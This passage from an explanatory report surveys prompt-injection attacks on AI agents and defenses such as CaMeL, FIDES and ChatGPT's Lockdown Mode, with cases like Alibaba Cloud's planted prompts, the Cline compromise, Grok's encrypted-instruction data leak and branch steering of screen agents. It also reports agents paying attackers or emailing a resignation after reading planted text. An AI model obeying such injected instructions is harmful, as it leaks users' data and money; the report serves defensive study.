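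In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay whatever it said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The label records that the payment details came from the file, but this didn't prevent the payment because the user had already endorsed the file as trusted. Without that endorsement, the system blocks the attack but also refuses to pay a genuine bill. The CaMeL paper discusses the same task and doesn't claim to stop this kind of attack.

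### Screens and web pages

Each of AgentDojo's tools has a clear function, such as sending an email to a given address. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has only clicks and keystrokes, and it normally looks at the screen before choosing each one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write the whole program without seeing the screen. The program includes branches for what might appear, such as one that closes a cookie notice. A separate vision model reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

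The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues report that the design retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The isolated version solved 57% of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defense when it had five attempts at each. It solved 28% on the first attempt, which is a better guide for someone who wants a task done once.

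Token use depended heavily on the design. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it resent the full history to the planning model at every step.

Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies, which are hard to apply to a screen. A click at a given position might log the user in or delete a file, and the interpreter can't determine which from the coordinates. This allows an attack they call branch steering. For example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, the vision model reports it as one, and the program takes the branch that clicks on it. The agent ends up on the attacker's website, although every step it took was in the approved program. Checking the page's code and asking a second vision model stopped some versions of the attack but not all.

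Browser agents can use more than a picture of the screen, because the browser tracks which website each piece of text came from. *SPIDES* (2026) uses this information to apply information-flow control to browsing. It also measures the share of harmless tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals from the user. This measure is useful because a design that completed 80% of tasks but needed ten approvals for each would not be much better than one that refused them, since the user would probably stop reading the requests. Google has brought some of these ideas into Chrome's own agent. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes that agent's design as partly inspired by CaMeL.

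Other work fills gaps in CaMeL. CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, so it may detect a forbidden step only after carrying out half the task. *CaMeLoT* also checks the whole program before it starts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to groups of agents, where text planted in a database that one agent reads can spread to the others.

For coding agents, Meta suggests filtering what the agent reads by author, with people reviewing anything the filter wrongly excludes. That could work inside a company whose engineers write most of the code. It would not help the developer who downloaded the setup file, because a stranger wrote the whole file.

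### Closer to a sandbox than to Rust

These designs mostly resemble Chrome's sandbox, because they limit what a component can do after an attacker has taken it over. Rust prevents buffer overflows, and its counterpart for prompt injection would be a model that no planted text could mislead.

Writing the program in advance also resembles control-flow integrity, the term both Beurer-Kellner and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues use for it. Like control-flow integrity, it is vulnerable to data-only attacks, because a forged address or a fake cookie notice can do harm without adding a step to the program. CaMeL's tags and FIDES's labels go further by following the data as well, but they record only where a value came from, not whether it is true.

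The agent designs are stronger than a browser's sandbox in one respect, because the interpreter in an agent can be a fairly small program in a memory-safe language. Garby and colleagues have shown that developers can prove important properties of it. Chrome's developers had to rely on large privileged components written in C++, which had memory flaws of their own. An agent built this way removes the problem of planted text adding new actions to its plan, provided the plan doesn't include following instructions found in that text, but it can at best manage the problem of planted text corrupting a permitted action.

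These designs demand more of users than a browser sandbox does. Sandboxing made Chrome use more memory, but people could still visit the same websites, and nobody had to write a policy for each one. Strict policies stop an agent from doing some of the work people want it for, such as paying the bills in a folder or following a colleague's emailed instructions. Its developer can allow that work by trusting more sources or asking users for more approvals, but each of these gives an attacker another way in.

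## Do AI companies and their customers have reason to pay for safer designs?

People with a lot to lose already have reason to pay for safer designs, but most users don't yet. Confining an agent limits what it can do, whereas memory-safe code can do the same job as the code it replaces. The losses that confinement prevents are also poorly documented, and they often fall on someone other than the company selling the agent.

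### Why an agent with more access sells better

Vendors of C and C++ software rejected most defenses that slowed programs by more than about 10%. Customers could make up for a slowdown with faster hardware, but that doesn't help with the main drawback of confining an AI agent, which is that some requests fail or need the user's approval.

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. According to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026), Meta promoted it as an agent that could send emails, book travel and keep a calendar. Users can also connect their bank balances, transactions and investments through the financial technology company Plaid. An agent like this is useful because it can read from many places and act in many others. But that gives it private data, text from strangers and a way to send messages, which are the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Removing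 any one of them would make the agent safer, but it could no longer check a hotel's email against the user's budget and send a reply.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group of leading AI developers, describes a similar problem with temporary permissions. An agent could hold each permission only while doing the task that needs it. But many people want agents for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from their inbox every day.

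A simple calculation shows when confinement is worthwhile. Let *d* be the share of tasks the user loses by confining the agent, *N* the number of tasks in a year, and *v* the value of each task. Let *q* be the yearly probability of an attack that confinement would stop, and *L* the part of the loss that falls on the user. The user gains from confinement if

*qL* > *dNv*.

In the tests described earlier, FIDES's task completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's. Suppose a user has 1,000 tasks a year, each worth $1, so confinement loses them $340. If an attack would cost them $5,000, confinement is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 6.8% a year. CaMeL's completion rate was only seven points lower, a loss of $70, so its threshold is 1.4%. For an executive whose stolen mail would cost $5 million, even the $340 loss is worthwhile if the chance of an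 attack is above about one in 15,000 a year.

The dollar amounts are invented, but they illustrate why the same setting can suit an executive but not most other people. Users notice a missing feature every day, while they may never hear about an attack that confinement prevented. If the stolen messages mostly concern other people, *L* is smaller and the user has even less reason to give anything up.

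### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional security setting, on 13 February for ChatGPT's enterprise, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions. Willison (2026) noted that free accounts were eligible, so users mainly give up features, rather than money, to use it.

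ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode blocks the last step of data theft, which is sending the data to the attacker. To steal a password from a chat, an attacker can plant instructions for ChatGPT to open a web address on the attacker's server with the password in it, then read the password in the server's log. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. It also can't retrieve images from the web, download files for analysis, or let code from its Canvas editor use the network.

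Lockdown Mode turns off some features completely, including agent mode and deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources. Personal users also lose ChatGPT's Finances feature and its shopping agents, according to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*. The mode also blocks ChatGPT from making changes in connected apps when those changes conflict with its protections.

Ordinary software enforces these limits, so a persuasive email can't get a model to bypass them. But an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still mislead ChatGPT into giving a wrong answer, and data may still leak through an app that stays connected. In larger organizations, administrators choose which apps to allow, and OpenAI advises against allowing actions whose results an attacker might see. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

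OpenAI made the mode optional because of the lost features. In the February announcement, it described the mode as meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and "not necessary for most users". Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, acknowledged "tradeoffs on functionality and utility" in a post that Willison quoted, but thought them worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk. Personal users can also turn the mode off for a single chat. That makes it more convenient, but they are most likely to do so when a task needs the web or an outside service, which is when the protection matters.

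Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined data thief. OpenAI's announcement largely supports this. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that some network features carry risks that the industry's mitigations don't yet fully address, and labels those features "Elevated Risk" so that users can decide for themselves. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once its safeguards have improved enough. The company therefore seems to expect that it will make open agents safer, not that most people will switch to Lockdown Mode. The number of people who turn the mode on would be the most direct measure of demand, but neither the announcement nor the help page includes that figure.

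### What other products restrict by default

Companies have turned on some architectural controls for everyone, mostly where users lose little. Frontier Model Forum describes link checks that stop an agent from automatically opening a web address that isn't already publicly indexed. An address containing a stolen password is new, so the agent won't open it automatically, but ordinary pages still work. OpenAI lists protection against theft through web addresses among ChatGPT's existing safeguards, separate from Lockdown Mode.

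Codex needs the developer's permission to use the network, and the developer can restrict it to certain sites and types of request. Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Hong reported that users had to approve each trade and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. A user who wants help choosing investments loses almost nothing from the ban on payments and withdrawals, and the ban stops a successful attacker from emptying the account.

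Few products go much further. Google's agent for Chrome borrows some ideas from CaMeL. The Frontier Model Forum praises CaMeL's guarantees but presents it as a design pattern and names no product built on it. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, but auto mode relies on a model's judgment, so it is a mitigation rather than an architectural change.

Default controls on outside tools are looser. Some developers offer directories of tools they have vetted, but they usually let users and companies add others. A strict directory would be safer, but it would exclude unusual tools that some customers need.

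### Banks can refuse unsafe agents

A customer's bank has a stronger reason than the customer to care about an agent's safety. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts. *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) reported that other major US banks were restricting agents too. Dimon's concern about "rogue agents" covers more than prompt injection, since an agent can also exceed its instructions without being attacked.

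These refusals could give AI companies a reason to pay for safer designs, which individual customers' choices don't. If an agent can't reach a bank account without meeting the bank's conditions, its maker can sell safety as a feature. JPMorgan told *Fortune* that it supports data sharing that customers authorize through open banking providers. Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing a protocol called Poppy, through which an agent would identify itself and get its user's permission. But a bank that knows whose agent it is dealing with still can't tell whether the agent is following instructions planted in a stranger's email. To deal with injection, the bank would also have to limit what the agent can do, as Scalable Capital did.

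### Attempts and losses in 2026

Demand for confinement depends on how often attacks cause harm, but the best evidence from 2026 counts attempts rather than harm. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches to exclude articles about prompt injection, it confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from two search services brought the total to about 15,300.

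Most of these injections came from site owners, not criminals. In the Common Crawl sample, owners had placed 81% of the injections on their own pages. Many were instructions to AI systems not to use the site's content, or attempts to reveal that a visitor was a bot. Others were requests for random numbers. About 1,500 were attempts to improve someone's reputation, for example by calling a page the only authoritative source on a topic.

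Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. Small models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure. Those figures describe crude attacks, since a search for known phrases can't find a note about a false company policy or a forged approval.

Google found similar material when it searched the same archive, which adds 2–3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year, though three months is too short a period to judge a trend with much confidence. Some pages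 contained instructions for an assistant to delete all of its user's files, but Google thought these were unlikely to work and attributed most of what it found to individuals running experiments or pranks.

Other attackers wanted money. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described two live campaigns discovered by the security company Zscaler. One used fake software documentation to tell coding agents that they needed to buy a $3 license key with cryptocurrency. When Zscaler sent its own test agent to the page, 4 of 26 models made the payment, but Zscaler did not identify any victims of the actual campaign. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were also developing tools for such attacks.

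Researchers kept finding weaknesses in major products. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July. Their demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but not that anyone had suffered a loss.

The attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, went further. Cline used a Claude-based agent to sort problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. An attacker put instructions in the titles of reports and exploited another weakness, in Cline's automated build system, to obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software. On 17 February the attacker released an unauthorized version that also installed the OpenClaw assistant on users' computers. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Cline withdrew the release and revoked the credential the same day, and found no evidence of exposed user data.

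This was a real compromise with limited known harm. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) judged the evidence more consistent with a security researcher's demonstration than with a malicious campaign, partly because OpenClaw is legitimate software. But the attacker had stolen the credentials three weeks earlier and could have used them to distribute something much worse.

Reports of "AI agent attacks" often include cases in which the attacker runs the agents. Hong cited a campaign in which criminals reportedly used three open-source agents to break into 27 or more organizations. Two of the victims together lost over 600,000 credit card records. Confining the victims' own agents would not have prevented this loss.

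### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

In December 2026 a large company admitted to planting instructions for its customers' agents. A developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool found that ordinary requests were returning errors after about an hour. Some responses contained more than 7,000 bytes of English text addressed to the developer's AI agent.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that the text contained a request for the computer's login name and public IP address, the email address attached to the developer's code, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's task, operating instructions and available tools. The cloud requests needed none of this information.

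Alibaba Cloud said on 2 December that a high rate of requests had triggered the prompt, which was a security measure against suspected automated abuse. It promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. Its explanation does not account for why the developer later got the same text from a single request that carried the tool's identifier. The developer did not supply the information, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had.

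The developer confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain, although another forum user could not reproduce the behavior. An agent that trusted everything from its official cloud provider would have had no reason to reject the request. Like many of the site owners in Khodayari and colleagues' study, Alibaba was using injection to deal with unwanted automated visitors. Pressure on criminals won't stop companies from doing this, but publicity seems to have worked here, since Alibaba responded within days.

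### Which rules bind the companies that sell agents

Product liability could move some losses from users to the companies that sell agents. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defects, even without proof of negligence. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, all member states have to update their laws by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that companies put on the market or into service from that date. Courts may have to decide when an updated version of an existing agent counts as a new product.

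The directive gives companies few ways to avoid liability for a defect. They can't exclude it by contract, and an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce it. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue for prompt injection, which was named in 2022. The law firm Reed Smith says that breaking cybersecurity requirements or failing to provide security updates can also make a product defective.

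A victim would still have to show that an agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under the directive, a product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so a CaMeL-style design would not be enough to prove a defect. A court would also consider the product's labels and instructions, and could reduce the damages if the user was partly at fault. OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels might therefore help it in court as well as inform its users.

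The larger limitation is that the directive covers only some kinds of loss: death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property and data that people use only for work. If planted text made an agent delete someone's family photos, the owner could have a claim. If the text made the agent send $2,000 to a criminal, the directive would not help, because it excludes purely financial losses. The directive would probably not cover the email agent that forwards a bank's messages either, because copying data doesn't destroy or corrupt it.

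Those excluded losses are the ones prompt injection is most likely to cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's warning that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. European data protection law still applies to leaks of personal data. A separate AI Liability Directive might have filled some of the gaps, but the European Commission withdrew its proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed renewed calls for such a law with one of its supporters in the European Parliament. A week later, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over reviving it.

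The Cyber Resilience Act adds binding security duties for connected products, and most of these duties start in December 2027. Most guidance specific to agents is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends limiting what agents can reach and asking users to confirm serious actions, but no company has to follow it. Companies also don't have to follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and its controls protect users only if developers implement them well. General security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 bind a company only when a law or contract requires them.

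Insurers could also reward safer designs by charging less for confined agents, but the discount would likely be small for ordinary users. Suppose one in 1,000 customers loses $5,000 each year. The expected annual loss is $5 per customer, and a $5 discount won't persuade anyone to give up $340 worth of completed tasks. An insurer covering a company's confidential mail could offer a much larger discount, but it would need data on how often attacks succeed, and the public record consists mostly of attempts.

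Large buyers can act without that data by writing specific restrictions into a contract, such as no live network access for any agent that reads customer records. A general level of resistance to injection is harder to demand. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks, so a buyer and a seller could disagree about whether a product met the requirement.

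### Why the change could be faster than it was for C and C++

A few companies supply most of the leading models and run them on their own servers. They can update a model or add a network restriction for all their users at once, whereas the maker of a cheap connected device may never update it. They also own the products under attack, so a successful attack can embarrass them. Google and Microsoft were in the same position when they moved toward memory-safe languages.

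Central control makes a quick fix possible but doesn't guarantee one. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) described a web page that gave xAI's Grok encrypted instructions along with the key. Grok decrypted the instructions and then sent the user's private data to the attacker in a web address. The encryption hid the instructions from filters that scanned the page. A researcher had reported the problem in June, but Grok was still leaking data in August. Blocking live requests to unknown addresses would have stopped the theft even if no one recognized the attack.

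Agent developers also have little old code to replace. They built most of their products after 2022, and the part that decides which tools a model may call is much smaller than an operating system. A company could redesign that part without rewriting the model or the tools.

Buyers also have better information. Customers in the 1990s could not compare how well two C programs resisted memory attacks, but AI companies now publish attack success rates for their models. These rates are imperfect and don't cover every tool a customer might connect, but they help a customer choose between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 20% of the time on the same test.

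### Why it could be slower

Insecure legacy systems are accumulating quickly because people are connecting agents to their mail, calendars and finances while the safer designs are still mostly research projects. Once a business has built its daily work around an agent that follows instructions in files, a stricter version will break that work. The same compatibility problem held back defenses for C, although with agents the obstacle is people's habits and permissions more than old source code.

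Third-party tools make central updates less effective. A model's developer can improve the model quickly, but it can't decide how thousands of outside tools label their data or what access each customer gives those tools. For CaMeL-style policies to work, someone has to determine whether each tool sends information out and who can see it, and the maker of a free add-on has little reason to do that.

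Confinement also hasn't yet brought a benefit like the smoother development Google got from Rust. It might if companies felt able to let a confined agent work for hours without asking for approval. For now, strict policies often lead to more approval requests.

Better mitigations may weaken demand further. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", so Google, at least, expects to keep improving its defenses. Each improvement lowers the chance of a successful attack, so the potential loss must be larger before confinement is worthwhile. If mitigations cut that chance from 2% to 0.1% a year, a user who would give up $70 worth of tasks under CaMeL would benefit only if an attack would cost them at least $70,000, up from $3,500.

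## What do other security histories and published forecasts suggest?

Other security histories suggest that a complete fix ends a problem quickly only when a few organizations can install it for everyone. Telephone companies installed such a fix to stop callers from controlling the network with tones. Web programmers have had an easy fix for SQL injection since the 1990s, but they have to apply it one query at a time, and many new flaws still appear. Phishing has never had a complete fix. Forecasts about prompt injection differ partly because forecasters rely on different histories.

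### SQL injection

Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting the visitor's text into a database query:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '[visitor's text]'
```

A visitor who types `Ann` gets Ann's record, but typing `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is true for every row, so the database returns all the customers. With a parameterized query, the programmer writes `WHERE name = ?` and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text only as a name to search for, even if it contains SQL.

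A placeholder can stand only for a value, not for a table or column, so a site that lets visitors choose how to sort a list has to check their choice against a fixed set of columns, which is also easy.

Parameterized queries, the fix for SQL injection, predate public descriptions of the attack. Java's standard database library offered them in 1997, and hackers were describing SQL injection in print by the end of 1998. Using parameterized queries in new code takes almost no extra work. Even so, David C puts the peak of SQL injection at around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of break-ins and data leaks to bring better defaults. An unsafe query works correctly for honest visitors, so a programmer can use it for years without noticing the flaw.

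### Is SQL injection now rare?

David C wrote on 8 December 2025 that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites". In the same week, MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues types of software flaw, ranked SQL injection second in its latest annual list, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Cross-site scripting, another attack on websites, ranked first.

Both can be right, because they count different things. MITRE ranks each weakness by the number of records in the public CVE catalogue that involve it and by their average severity. It doesn't consider how many people use the faulty software, so a flaw in a plugin with 50 users counts as much as an equally severe one in a plugin with 5 million. CVE records also mostly describe distributed software rather than one company's own website. SQL injection could have become rare on the sites most people visit while remaining common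 in published software.

According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the number of SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000 in a year. The increase doesn't prove that programmers got worse, because the whole catalogue grew and fewer records had a weakness assigned in the previous year's data.

The record of exploited flaws supports David C's view more than the ranking does. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* analyzed 182 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. SQL injection was not in the top ten, and cross-site scripting came tenth. In the main ranking, MITRE linked four exploited flaws to SQL injection and seven to cross-site scripting, compared with 14 to use-after-free and 12 to out-of-bounds writes. MITRE warns that some kinds of attack are harder to detect than others, so these counts may be too low for some weaknesses.

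But operating system command injection topped the exploited list, with 20 flaws. In this weakness, a program pastes outside text into a command for the operating system. Programmers can usually prevent this by passing the text separately, much as they do with SQL, so this is another old flaw with a simple fix. Zorz reported that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to "stubborn weaknesses", which have been in MITRE's Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Three of the ten most common weaknesses would have met MITRE's 2007 definition of "unforgivable", meaning a well-documented mistake with an obvious and trivial attack.

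David C's statement is therefore plausible for well-maintained websites but too optimistic for software in general. Parameterized queries remove the flaw from a program that uses them throughout, but many programs still don't do so nearly three decades after the fix became available.

### Cross-site scripting and safer frameworks

Cross-site scripting harms a website's visitors rather than its database. An attacker posts a comment containing a script, and the site puts the comment on a page. Every later visitor's browser runs the script, which can act on the site as that visitor. Microsoft engineers named the attack in 2000.

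The basic fix is to encode special characters before displaying them. If the site replaces `<` with `&lt;`, the browser shows the character instead of treating it as the start of a tag. At first programmers had to remember to do this for each piece of text, and one omission was enough to leave a site open to attack. Web frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build sites, later made encoding automatic, including Django in 2008 and React from its release in 2013. To insert raw HTML, a React programmer has to use a property called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, which a reviewer can search for as easily as an unsafe block in Rust.

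Changing the default matters because small error rates add up. Suppose a programmer handles text correctly 99% of the time, and a site inserts outside text in 500 places. The chance of getting all 500 right is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If the framework handles all but five of those places, the chance rises to 0.99^5, or about 95%.

Automatic encoding is a less complete fix than parameterized queries. Text that is harmless in a paragraph may be dangerous as a link address, because an address can contain a script. A site that allows formatted posts also has to filter tags, allowing some and blocking others, and the filter can make mistakes. An agent that follows a stranger's setup file has a similar but harder problem, because safe English sentences can't be listed the way safe HTML tags can.

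Frameworks also protect only the sites that use them. Starting a new site with one is easy, but moving an old site to one can mean rebuilding its pages. Cross-site scripting stayed first in MITRE's latest ranking, and the number of records for it rose by more than 3,000.

### Telephone tones

Telephone fraud is the clearest case of a redesign that worked. Schneier recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that callers in the 1960s used a 2600-hertz whistle to make free calls. Others imitated the sounds of coins dropping in a pay phone, or the tones that repair equipment used. AT&T could change its tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but the fraud didn't end until the phone system stopped carrying commands and voices on the same line.

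Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, sent the commands over a separate channel, so tones whistled into a phone could no longer control the network. AT&T had to redesign its switches, which must have been expensive. But it owned the switches and lost money on the free calls, so it had the power and a reason to replace them. Customers could keep their old phones.

This ended fraud by tone, but not all telephone fraud. The new system's designers assumed that every company on the control channel was honest, and criminals who got access to it later intercepted the text-message codes that protect bank accounts. An agent that obeys only a trusted channel would be vulnerable in the same way if an attacker got into that channel.

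### Phishing

Phishing tricks a person instead of a program, usually with a message that appears to come from someone they trust. It has no complete fix, because people have to read messages from strangers and act on some of them. Companies filter mail, train staff and require a second approval for large payments, and they have to keep paying for these defenses.

A good design can still make one kind of phishing harmless. A passkey replaces a password with a secret key that works only on the website it was created for. Someone fooled by a fake bank site can't hand the key over, because the browser checks the site's address. CaMeL's fixed program protects an agent in a similar way, by limiting what a successful deception can do. But a passkey doesn't help if the victim sends money to a criminal or installs a criminal's software. The attackers who hacked the cryptocurrency exchange Binance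 used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Models may eventually resist deception better than people do. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, described a study in which Anthropic replaced one of a coding agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these actions. However, Anthropic sells auto mode, and the study tested dangerous commands rather than prompt injection. A company can also update every copy of a model at once, which it can't do with people, but the copies tend to fall for the same message.

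### Why the cheapest fix didn't work best

| Problem | Complete fix? | When it arrived | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Yes, for values in queries | By 1997, before the attack was widely known | Almost none in new code, but old queries need changing one at a time | Second in MITRE's ranking, but outside the top ten exploited weaknesses |
| Cross-site scripting | Nearly, with exceptions for some links and formatted text | Automatic in major frameworks from about 2008 | Low for new sites, higher for old ones | First in MITRE's ranking and tenth among exploited weaknesses |
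| Telephone tones | Yes | 1980s, about 20 years after the fraud began | Redesigned switches across the network | Fraud through the separate control channel |
| Phishing | No | – | Continuing costs of filters, training and checks | Most of the problem, apart from password theft where people use passkeys |

The number of people who had to act explains these outcomes better than price does. The telephone network needed the most expensive fix, but only a few companies had to replace their switches, and the flaw was eliminated. SQL injection is still widespread despite having the cheapest fix, which required millions of programmers to write each query safely, often with no one checking.

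Prompt injection could follow either pattern. If researchers found a way to make the model itself immune, a handful of AI companies could deploy the fix for most users, as AT&T did. Current designs also need someone to write policies for each tool and decide which sources to trust, which spreads the work over thousands of developers, as with SQL injection.

### Which history each forecaster relies on

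In December 2025, OpenAI predicted that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It expected attackers to keep adapting, and said that an agent may meet planted instructions in almost anything it reads and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. In one of its tests, an email made an agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

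OpenAI's forecast resembles the history of phishing, a permanent problem whose losses can fall. OpenAI wants people to be able to trust an agent as they would a very competent, security-conscious colleague. That is a reasonable goal for many tasks, but even careful colleagues sometimes fall for scams, so it is a lower standard than parameterized queries meet against SQL injection.

In May 2024, Schneier compared prompt injection to the security history of the telephone network. He expected piecemeal defenses until "someday" a researcher works out how to separate data from control. On this view, the problem may last a long time but could then end fairly abruptly. Schneier also gave a reason to doubt the comparison. A language model is useful because the text it reads changes what it does, whereas a telephone switch never needed to respond to what callers were saying.

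David C's forecast is more pessimistic than the history of SQL injection alone would suggest. If developers add language models to most applications without planning for injection, David C expects a wave of breaches like the one that followed the spread of SQL. David C also doubts that anything as good as parameterized queries will arrive to end it, for the technical reasons behind the phrase "inherently confusable deputy".

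In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher who contributes to the software security group OWASP, predicted that defenders will depend on fast detection and containment until models and the software around them can enforce firm boundaries between privileges (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). This is close to Schneier's view. Fogel also warned that familiar forms of containment can fail with agents. Fogel said lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

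The most optimistic statements come from Anthropic and rely on test results rather than security history. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in mid-2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". An outside company then made 720 attempts in 72 scenarios against three Claude models running auto mode, and none succeeded. If each scenario counts as one observation, that result is still consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 4%.

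### The "Challenger disaster" predicted for 2026

The most specific forecast is in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, where Willison (2026) predicted in January that coding agent security would suffer a "Challenger disaster" within a year. The name refers to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, after NASA had become used to flying with a known fault. Willison argued that programmers, himself included, were giving coding agents nearly unlimited access and taking each safe run as evidence that this was fine. His worst case was a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to every software package its victims can publish.

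By early December, no known attack matched Willison's prediction. The theft of Cline's publishing credentials in February came closest, since an injection led to an unauthorized release of a coding agent, but it did little known harm. The Binance theft was far larger, and an expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* considered the company's AI tools part of the attack. But that theft involved a fake job interview, which makes it look more like phishing than like the disaster Willison predicted.

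Other evidence from the year is mixed. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and none got it to reveal its secrets. A month later, Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy those instructions into new documents, which could then pass them on. After 144 days' notice, Microsoft still had no defense that covered the whole class of attack.

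In August, Willison hoped that auto mode would prove him wrong by the end of the year. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code that worked 80% of the time with auto mode on. The agent unpacked a downloaded archive containing a file named after one of Python's standard modules, then ran ordinary-looking code that loaded the attacker's file instead of the real module. In a few runs the agent noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the cleanup command. Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed an instruction from the attacker, but the attacker's code still ran on the user's computer.

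Willison admitted in January that he makes a similar prediction every six months and that it never comes true. This record gives a rough base rate. If he started when he named the attack in September 2022, he had been wrong about six times. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event in the next period as

*P* = (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

where *s* is the number of times it has happened in *n* periods. With no disasters in six half-years, the chance is 1/8 for the next half-year and 2/9, or about 22%, for the next full year. The rule assumes that the risk stays constant, although agents were gaining access and models were getting harder to fool. But if the chance was anywhere near 22%, a year without a disaster is only weak evidence against Willison's reasoning.

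### Forecasting questions

Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting sites, appear to have no scored questions about prompt injection itself. The nearest scored question is much broader. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked on Metaculus whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. That was a good forecast, but it is almost no evidence about hijacked email agents.

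Metaculus' open question *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) had a median forecast of July 2028 from 14 forecasters. It asks about an AI getting into systems outside its assigned environment, which could happen without prompt injection.

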